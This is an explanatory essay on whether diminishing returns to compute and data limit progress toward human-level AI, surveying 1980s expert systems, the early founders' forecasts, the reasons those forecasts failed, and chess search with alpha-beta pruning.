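# Diminishing returns to compute and data in AI: the limitation arguments of the 1980s and whether they bound progress toward human-level AI

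## What diminishing returns means, and what AI was in the 1980s

Returns diminish when each additional unit of an input yields less improvement than the one before. In artificial intelligence (AI), the inputs are mainly processing power and data, and the question is whether adding more eventually stops improving the systems, and if so at what level of ability. Many computer scientists in the 1980s thought improvement would stop well short of a human mind. The field's founders had forecast human-level machines within a generation, but none had appeared, and neither faster computers nor more examples seemed likely to produce them. Since about 2020, AI companies have spent enormous sums on both inputs in the hope that more would keep helping, so the old arguments can now be checked against the results.

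Human-level AI means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. A system that is superhuman at only one task, as a pocket calculator is at long division, meets neither definition. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of superintelligence in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Muehlhauser 2016).

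### Neural networks, training and compute

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are long calculations built from simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as "if it is negative, output zero". Its output feeds further units, layer after layer. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and they store what the network has learned.

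Training sets the parameters; nobody writes them by hand. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which way to change each parameter to shrink the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this with more examples for a very long time. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next piece of that text.

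Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because it is a total, a slow machine can do as much compute as a fast one if it runs for longer. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion pieces of text. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, which matches the figure in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run in its mid-2026 listing, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

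### Three shapes of return

"Diminishing returns" can describe curves that behave very differently in the long run. The table below shows examples, using invented numbers on an invented scale of ability. Each row has ten times the compute of the row above it.

| Compute (multiple of the start) | Logarithmic | Power law toward a ceiling of 90 | Hard cap at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
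| 10 | 20 | 58 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 74 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 82 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 86 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 88 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 89 | 40 |

In the logarithmic column, ability rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so each 10-point gain requires ten times as much extra compute as the one before. The first 10 points take 9 extra units, the next 10 take 90, and the last 10 in the table take 900,000. Returns per unit diminish at every step, but ability has no upper limit, so anyone who can keep multiplying compute by ten can reach any score.

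The power-law column follows the formula 90 − 64 × C^(−0.3), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to the ceiling of 90, so the gains run 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The gains never reach zero, but their total is finite, and no amount of compute beyond the last row would add more than about one more point. Researchers often plot errors instead of ability, and the same curve then falls toward a floor. A power law need not have a ceiling, or a floor above zero, so whether one exists must be established separately.

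People usually mean a hard cap when they say that a technology has "hit a wall". Ability rises to 40 and stays there. Up to a thousandfold increase, the capped column is identical to the logarithmic one. A researcher with data only from those rows could not tell which curve the system was on. So neither a smooth trend nor a slowing one is good evidence of whether a cap lies ahead.

Shrinking gains alone do not determine how far a system can go. They rule out reaching human level only if the system's performance has a ceiling below that level. If human level on this scale were 60, the power-law system would pass it with less than a hundredfold increase in compute, the logarithmic system would reach it with a hundred-thousandfold increase, and the capped system would never reach it. If human level were 95, the logarithmic system would reach it after a roughly 300-million-fold increase, and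 the other two never would. A measurement can also have a ceiling when the ability it measures does not. For example, a pupil who scores 100 percent on an exam can keep learning but cannot score any higher.

Some real systems show this logarithmic shape. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published charts of its accuracy on a mathematics contest for elite high-school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute. In an essay, Forethought interprets the charts as showing very serious diminishing returns. The essay also puts the training compute for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 FLOP. Each model took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor and was perceptibly better. Scaling up compute was the most productive approach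 anyone had found, even though needing 70 times the resources for a perceptible improvement would count as failure in most of life.

Whether a gain is profitable is a separate question from whether returns are diminishing. Forethought notes that the cost of a point of ability may rise steeply while its value rises even faster. For example, a slight improvement in reliability may greatly increase a system's earnings if it lets the system replace an hour of skilled work. A company in that situation would rationally keep buying compute long after returns had begun to diminish.

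### What kind of limit

Suppose that progress does stall somewhere. The stall could have one of three causes, and they have very different consequences.

A limit on progress may lie in the method, in the supply of an input, or in the task itself. If it lies in the method, one kind of program may be unable to get past some level, or may need absurd resources to do so, while a different kind gets past it easily. If it lies in supply, the method would keep improving with more of the input, but nobody can provide the next tenfold increase. Forethought lists power, chip fabrication and running out of training data among the constraints that could end the present growth. If it lies in the task, no machine of any design could do better. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running.

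A limit on one method lasts only until someone finds another method, and a shortage of an input lasts only until someone finds more of it or learns to use less. Only a limit on every possible machine is permanent. Such a limit is by far the hardest to prove, because the proof has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. The human brain is evidence against such a limit on human-level AI, because it reaches that level with a modest supply of energy and far less text than the internet contains. Unless brains work by means that no machine could reproduce, some machine can reach human level too.

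Many disputes about the future of AI come from confusing these three. Someone shows that a method scales badly and concludes that the goal is out of reach. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains usually marks a problem as intractable, "or at least is intractable to the approach you are using", as Forethought puts it. People tend to overlook that qualification. In 1969, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions of neural networks could not do certain things. Funders drew a conclusion about all neural networks, and funding for the whole field then dwindled to almost nothing, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser cites.

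Optimists make the opposite mistake when they conclude from the existence of brains that today's methods will match them, or that someone can afford the attempt.

### AI in the 1980s

The AI that critics assessed in the 1980s was almost nothing like a modern language model. Its most visible commercial form was the expert system, a program that performs a professional task by applying rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold a computer called the VAX-11/780 in many combinations of cabinets, drives, cables and circuit boards. A typical order had about 90 components. R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams that showed the technician where everything went.

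According to *R1* (McDermott, 1980), the program held a database of 420 components and 772 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". One rule, simplified, was: if the current job is fitting modules into a box, the next module is a certain terminal interface with no panel space assigned, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check the panel space. The program repeatedly found a rule whose conditions matched the partial configuration and carried out its action. Each cycle took about 150 milliseconds. An average order in the formal trial took 1,056 rule firings and two and a half minutes of processor time.

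R1's rules came largely from conversations with specialists at DEC. McDermott was tutored in the basics for five or six days and repeatedly read two manuals. Within about four months he had a version with fewer than 200 rules about the task, which handled simple orders but made mistakes on complex ones. He spent another four months showing its output to the specialists, asking what was wrong, and fixing or splitting the rules responsible. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. After McDermott corrected them, R1 configured all 50 orders properly.

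*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short teaching summary, reports that R1/XCon had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 at 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. The textbook account in Muehlhauser gives $40 million. Either way, the savings were large enough to start a boom in expert systems. By 1988 DEC had 40 in service, and DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. In 1981 Japan had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium. The excitement was mostly about useful narrow programs, and few experts of the time still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

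MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, was the other standard example. In his mid-1980s lecture *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Herbert Simon described how such programs worked. They stored diseases with their symptoms, selected the diseases that fitted a patient, requested further tests to distinguish between them, and reweighted the diagnoses as results came in.

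R1 shows why people who knew these systems expected so little from faster hardware. On a computer a thousand times as fast, R1 would have finished an order in about a sixth of a second and produced the same configuration. It could handle only the cases its 772 rules covered, and covering more required a person to write more rules.

Chess programs were different because they played better on faster machines. Simon reported that the strongest programs played at master level and might examine a million or more branches of the game before a move, while human masters seldom looked at more than about a hundred. The programs' speed made up for what they did not know about chess. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a note by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the prestige of chess also led computer companies to lend their most powerful machines and researchers to build special hardware.

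By the same account, the power available to a single program elsewhere in AI stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. Researchers used the improvements in hardware to buy cheaper machines and more of them, and the price of the computers used in the field fell from the equivalent of millions of dollars to a few thousand. At 1 MIPS, even counting every instruction as a full arithmetic operation, the Grok 4 training run would have taken about 16 trillion years, over a thousand times the age of the universe.

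Memory was just as tight. Much of the field used DEC machines that could directly address only 2^18 words, a little over a megabyte. Scott Fahlman (1980), in *Computing Facilities*, a buyer's guide for AI laboratories, called this "woefully inadequate" and said it had seriously impeded recent progress. He expected the coming personal research machines to have about a megabyte of main memory and 100 megabytes of disk, and he advised new laboratories to budget $50,000 to $70,000 per researcher for equipment.

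In the 1970s, Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks such as seeing. His later estimate, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), was larger. He estimated that matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS, and scaled that up by the size of the brain to 100 million MIPS. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is crude, and the result could be off by a large factor, but a 1 MIPS machine would have been enough only if the estimate were a hundred million times too high.

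Meanwhile, neural networks were coming back. Researchers had found workable ways to train networks with several layers, which the simple networks of the 1960s did not have. The Winter 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, carried one essay on neural nets and another, by the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, on "the new connectionism", as the movement was known. Schwartz also wrote one of the decade's main critiques of AI. The networks were tiny by later standards, and nobody could yet say how a millionfold increase in compute would affect them.

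In this setting, researchers made three arguments against reaching human-level AI by adding computing power and data. Schwartz argued that the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a much faster machine gets only slightly further. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that the real problem was knowledge, since programs had no adequate way to express the common sense that people bring to a task, and speed would not supply it. Theorists had also begun to prove that learning from examples, the obvious way for machines to acquire what they needed, could itself require an impossible amount of computation.

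## Why the founders expected human-level AI from a few ideas

The critics of the 1980s were answering thirty years of forecasts. Alan Turing made the first detailed one in 1950, and a few other researchers added theirs over the next two decades.

### The forecasts

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. That is a much lower bar than human-level AI, but Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

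Turing thought the game would need a memory of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 174,000 digits, roughly 5,700 times less. Speed did not worry him, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The remaining task was to write the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people could do the job in fifty years. At that rate they would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 billion digits, but only if all sixty worked every day of the year and, as Turing added, none of their work was thrown away.

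Turing wanted a quicker way than programming an adult mind, so he suggested programming a child's and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would have little to program.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested money to bring ten researchers together for two months in 1956. They assumed that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped the summer would bring a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language, the forming of concepts and self-improvement. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to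 simulate many higher functions of the brain. Still, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", but that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of the machines. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that within the same ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. His broadest prediction, which he did not date, was that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable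 Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture.

Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. One had learned to tell two printed characters apart, another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems, and a third played a fair game of checkers. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position.

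I. J. Good was the most explicit about how he reached his dates. His lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) described two ways to build an intelligent machine: imitate the physiology of the brain, or analyze intelligent activities one by one and program a computer to reproduce them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if people built one within the century at all, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989.

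Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1978 as his date. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million involved creatures in human form. He argued that the hard part must therefore be something like the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times as much money, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton only a small percentage more. He estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He based this on an assumed ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and thought it might be too high because electronic components would soon run a million times as fast as neurons. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and bet "odds on" that it did not. By 1970 he had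 moved his date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Marvin Minsky used less arithmetic in his forecasts. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

### Two quotations that mislead

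In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's argument rested on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a machine keeps accounts fifty times as fast as a person and moves earth twice as fast. While machines are scarce, it is more efficient to have them keep the accounts and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some unprogrammed problem-solving and face-to-face services.

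Given this context, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. The context does make clear that Simon was not predicting an economy without human workers. But comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job, and Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". On the plainest reading, he expected machines to be capable of all human work by 1980 and thought it would still make sense to leave some of it to people.

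The other quotation, from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, is less reliable. In it, Minsky promises a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky vehemently denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford while he researched the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could survey the moon for months unaided, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore not good evidence of what Minsky believed, and his signed statement of 1967 already shows his optimism.

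### The reasoning behind the forecasts

The founders seldom laid out their argument in full, but it can be pieced together from their writing. They believed that intelligence is a mechanism and that a computer can imitate any mechanism somebody can describe. They also believed that a few general principles underlie all intelligent behavior, including chess and mathematical proof, which a program can do without eyes or hands. In their view, early programs had begun to capture those principles in these two fields, and existing machines were nearly powerful enough. They concluded that a small group of clever people could write the remaining programs in a decade or two.

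Of the founders' claims, only the claim that intelligence is a mechanism concerns whether human-level AI is possible. The others concern when it will arrive, and those are the ones that turned out to be wrong.

The founders were open about their belief in a few principles. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behavior. They added, with hindsight, that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. Turing had been more careful. He mentioned two possible starting points, chess and giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English, treated them as equals, and said he did not know which was right.

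Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what anyone could have known in 1955, and concluded that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The people who wrote it included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer and the founder of information theory. They had a record of building simple models of hard problems and using them to make useful machines. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do, and nothing then known suggested that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

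Armstrong and colleagues also give two objections a careful reader could have raised. The early successes might have been the easy ones. And IBM's 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from it was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

### What other researchers expected

Most early AI papers contain no forecast, so the published forecasts come disproportionately from enthusiasts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said an IBM 704 with a larger memory might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, told the same audience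 that recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that existed, and that inventing it could be very hard.

Donald Michie ran the first survey in 1972, asking 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and gives the median answer as fifty years, which was further off than in almost every survey since. The median is approximate because respondents chose from about five options. The survey took place sixteen years after Dartmouth, after plenty of time for disappointment, so it is poor evidence of what the respondents would have said in 1956.

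By 1977, McCarthy had given up on his original schedule for human-level AI, but he still hoped that one or two very good ideas would be enough. According to Moravec, he had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In his 1973 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was still confident that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can do. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project with a substantial chance of success by a given date, and he compared the difficulty to that of designing a new animal from its DNA. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years.

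Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. Armstrong and colleagues collected published predictions from all periods and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Experts did no better than anyone else. Good's 1959 forecast and Simon's 1960 forecast, both of twenty years, fall in the middle of that range, as do many later forecasts that also failed.

### Why the forecasts failed

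At a conference in 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Historians and participants have offered four explanations for why AI was harder, and they have different implications for whether progress must eventually stop.

Moravec held that AI in its first decades lacked computing power more than ideas. By his estimate, the brain was 100 million times as powerful as the 1 MIPS machines that researchers used. When Turing offered reassurance about speed, he compared one component with one nerve cell, which shows how the founders could have missed a gap that large. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, many of them working at once, while the computers of the time did one small operation after another. If each neuron's firing counts as one operation, a machine that works a thousand times as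 fast as a neuron, one step at a time, is still 86 million times slower than the whole brain. Good and Shannon both remarked on how much the brain does in parallel, but neither seems to have concluded that human-level AI would take longer as a result.

Modern systems give some support to Moravec. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to produce each piece of text, roughly two for each of its parameters. A 1 MIPS computer would take about four days to do this, even with the trained network and enough memory to hold it. No researcher in 1975 could have discovered by experiment that such a network was worth building.

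Lack of speed cannot be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the programs of the 1960s would become intelligent on modern hardware, and they do not, except at game-playing and a few similar tasks. Faster machines instead made other kinds of program practical.

If computers keep getting cheaper, a shortage of computing power delays progress but does not cap it. Closing a 100-million-fold gap takes about 27 doublings, or 40 to 53 years at one doubling every eighteen months to two years. According to Muehlhauser, the only three individual forecasts of human-level AI found from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz, all extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate for the brain. The gap has since closed. At Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS, a brain would take about 160,000 years to do as many operations as xAI used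 to train Grok 4. Since people grow up in about twenty years, either his estimate is much too low or present training methods waste most of the computation they use.

**Success on toy problems did not generalize.** Much early research used "blocks worlds", imaginary or carefully lit scenes of only a few wooden blocks. Brooks, who knew this work well, insists that everyone's ambitions went beyond blocks. Researchers thought blocks were where, with the tools they had, they could make progress on problems that mattered for general intelligence. Danny Hillis first visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974, when it was growing very rapidly. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

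Small scenes make a program look more capable than it is, for two reasons. First, the program can try nearly every possibility, because three blocks make only 6 different towers, while ten make 3.6 million. Second, the programmer can list every relevant fact beforehand, which nobody can do for a kitchen. The failure to scale up therefore exposed a lasting limit on those methods, since a somewhat faster computer can handle only a few more blocks. That limit does not necessarily apply to other methods.

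Good recorded a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading when the number of components was too small, much as a scale model can mislead an engineer. The networks of the early 1960s had at most a few thousand simulated neurons. Researchers took the success of symbolic programs on small problems as a sign that the programs would scale, and many later took the weakness of small networks as a sign that large ones would fail, but the experiments were too small to settle either question.

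**The programs lacked knowledge.** The Dartmouth proposal had hardly addressed where a program would get its facts, and the lack was clearest in machine translation. In 1963 Shannon called its results mediocre and suspected that first-rate translation would require the computer to have at least a primitive notion of the text's meaning. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled all its funding for the work.

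Turing's own figures show how optimistic he was about the size of the program and the labor it would take. By his estimate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held 2×10^9 binary digits, twice what he allowed for the entire program. His 3,000 years of programmers' labor also look small next to the million person-years spent on AI research by 2018, according to Brooks. The labor comparison is loose, since Turing was estimating the labor for a single program with no wasted work, while researchers write thousands of programs and throw most of them away. But it suggests that more than labor was missing.

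Missing knowledge limits a machine only while people have to write it in by hand. Turing proposed a child machine, which would learn instead, to get around that limit. But neither he nor the Dartmouth group knew whether a machine could learn enough from the number of examples people could collect.

**The founders misjudged which tasks were easy.** People find chess and algebra hard but can easily see a cup and pick it up. For computers, nearly the reverse is true, a pattern later known as Moravec's paradox. People judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it seems to take, and seeing seems effortless because a large part of the brain does it without their noticing. Turing came close to this point in 1950 when he guessed that most of the brain's storage was used to retain visual impressions, but he then set vision aside because the imitation game did not need it.

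McCarthy gave a good example of the mistake in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989). His first robotics proposal had promised, within a couple of years, a robot that would assemble a Heathkit, a hobbyist's electronics kit full of wiring and soldering. By 1989 nobody had done it. He explained that "one only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see". Simon is a partial exception. In 1960 he had already said that people would keep their greatest advantage in their flexible hands and senses, and in legs that can cross rough ground.

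This kind of error explains only why the predicted date was too early. Vision always required a great deal of computing, and a forecaster who had known that would have predicted a later year.

None of the four establishes a limit on every possible machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest to claiming one at the time. His 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* attacked the field's methods and predicted that its early successes would give way to stagnation. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, but notes that he often called a task impossible for a digital computer when he meant impossible with the programming techniques of the 1960s. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could work directly toward building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about machines that were not digital. Armstrong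 and colleagues observe that digital computers later beat every human at chess and won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of the ambiguity that Dreyfus had thought computers could not handle.

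## Search and the cost of looking further ahead

A program that plans ahead has to consider what it could do now, what might happen next, and what it could do then. Computer scientists represent these possibilities as a tree. The root is the present situation, and each branch is an action that leads to a new situation with branches of its own. With a branching factor of b (the number of actions available in each situation) and a depth of d (the number of steps the program looks ahead), the tree ends in b^d situations. Each further step therefore multiplies the work by b. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and in the 1970s and 1980s it was a standard reason for doubting that faster computers would make AI much more capable.

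A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. Searching two half-moves (or plies) ahead, one by each player, therefore means examining 1,225 positions. Four half-moves means 1.5 million positions, and six means 1.8 billion. A machine 1,000 times as fast can search only about two half-moves deeper in the same time, and a machine a trillion times as fast can search just under eight deeper. A game of 80 half-moves has about 10^123 possible lines to search, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

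Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and score the positions they have reached with an evaluation function, which adds up points for features of the position, such as one for each pawn and three for each knight. The program then works backward through the tree. It takes the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

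### Alpha-beta pruning

Most of the search tree has no effect on the decision, and alpha-beta pruning skips much of it without changing the answer. According to McCarthy's *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, he found the idea in 1956 but had it mixed up with another, and Tim Hart and Mike Levin of MIT clarified it around 1960. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno discovered it independently and was the first to publish it, in 1963.

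Suppose that White is choosing between a knight move and a queen move, and the program looks two half-moves ahead.

1. The program tries the knight move and examines all of Black's replies. The best of them leaves White one pawn ahead, so White can be sure of at least +1. This guaranteed minimum is alpha.
2. The program tries the queen move. The first reply it examines wins White's queen, for a score of −8.
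3. Black may have an even stronger reply, but that no longer matters. The queen move is worth −8 at most, and White already has +1. The program drops the queen move without examining Black's other 34 replies.

Beta is the equivalent for Black, the score Black can hold White to by choosing an earlier alternative the program has already found. If White has a move that scores above beta, Black would never allow the position to arise, so the program stops examining it.

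The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with the queen move, it would have had no alpha to compare it with and would have examined all 35 replies. In the ideal case, the program always tries the best move first. To show that a move is good, it must then consider every reply by the opponent, but only one good answer to each reply. Examining all the branches only at every other level halves the exponent, so for an even depth d, the number of final positions falls from b^d to 2b^(d/2) − 1.

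| Half-moves ahead | Final positions, full search | Final positions, ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2.8×10^15 | 105 million |
| 12 | 3.4×10^18 | 3.7 billion |

The work still grows exponentially with depth, but each extra half-move now multiplies it by about 6 instead of 35, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can search about four half-moves deeper.

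A program that could always identify the best move would not need to search, but crude guesses about move order work surprisingly well. The killer heuristic, for example, first tries moves that succeeded in similar positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reported that most strong game-playing programs searched within a small constant factor of the ideal. McCarthy complained that Donald Knuth's careful mathematical analysis of alpha-beta was almost entirely irrelevant because Knuth had assumed that the program tries moves in random order. He presumed that Knuth had made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable.

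### The argument that search caps AI

In 1972, before funding more AI research, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, came out in 1973, and British support for the field shrank sharply afterward.

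Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively. He thought this was especially clear in automatic theorem proving, where the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". In speech recognition, he wrote, a program could learn from more and more speakers only if its vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.

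Lighthill attributed the success of some programs to the human knowledge built into them. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. People had written the whole evaluation function, and the machine only applied it quickly and reliably a few moves ahead. He concluded that programs could escape the combinatorial explosion only in narrow fields where people had supplied the necessary knowledge, so a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever. He reported that researchers had generally concluded that nobody would build a general system that could learn using a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, a forecast that proved correct.

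Jacob Schwartz of New York University returned to the subject in his 1986 report *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, an opponent, summarized the case in his notes, perhaps more crudely than Schwartz had made it. In his account, Schwartz presumed that combinatorial explosion was the main limit on AI programs and held that researchers should pick out sharply defined mathematical problems, such as steering a robot around obstacles, and find efficient methods for them. McCarthy compared the ideal result of this approach to the solution of nim, a game of taking objects from piles in which a short calculation gives the winning move without search. He replied that too few mechanisms of intelligence correspond to problems that mathematics can solve in this way.

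McCarthy offered chess as a counterexample. Nobody had found a formula for it, yet Hans Berliner's program Hitech had just won the Pennsylvania championship against human players, using brute force and a good deal of chess knowledge. McCarthy thought the main obstacle in AI was knowledge rather than search.

The explosion limits how deep a program can look. To show that it also limits how well a program can perform, a critic needs a second premise, that human-level performance requires more depth than is feasible. Jim Gillogly, who programmed the chess program TECH, had tried to find the greatest feasible depth for his 1978 dissertation at Carnegie-Mellon. In the Usenet post *Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) recalled putting it at about 13 half-moves, using some 400,000 processors in parallel. As he remembered it, the speed of light would have kept him from adding more.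 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the champion chess machine Belle, had suggested 11. Gillogly had no good estimate of how strongly a program searching 13 half-moves would play, but he guessed that it would find tactical ideas so deep that they would look like strategy.

### What extra search bought in chess

Thompson measured the value of looking further ahead by having Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth. He converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used to compare chess players. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Any given rating difference corresponds to the same expected percentage anywhere on the scale.

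In 1982 the chess program Belle gained an average of 246 rating points for each extra half-move of search between depths of 3 and 8. A second experiment, with J. H. Condon, measured a gain of 217 between depths of 4 and 9. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results that followed. Hitech gained 195 points per half-move, and Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232. Two other programs gained 228 and 200. Two teams varied speed or time instead of depth and found gains of 109 and 156 points per doubling.

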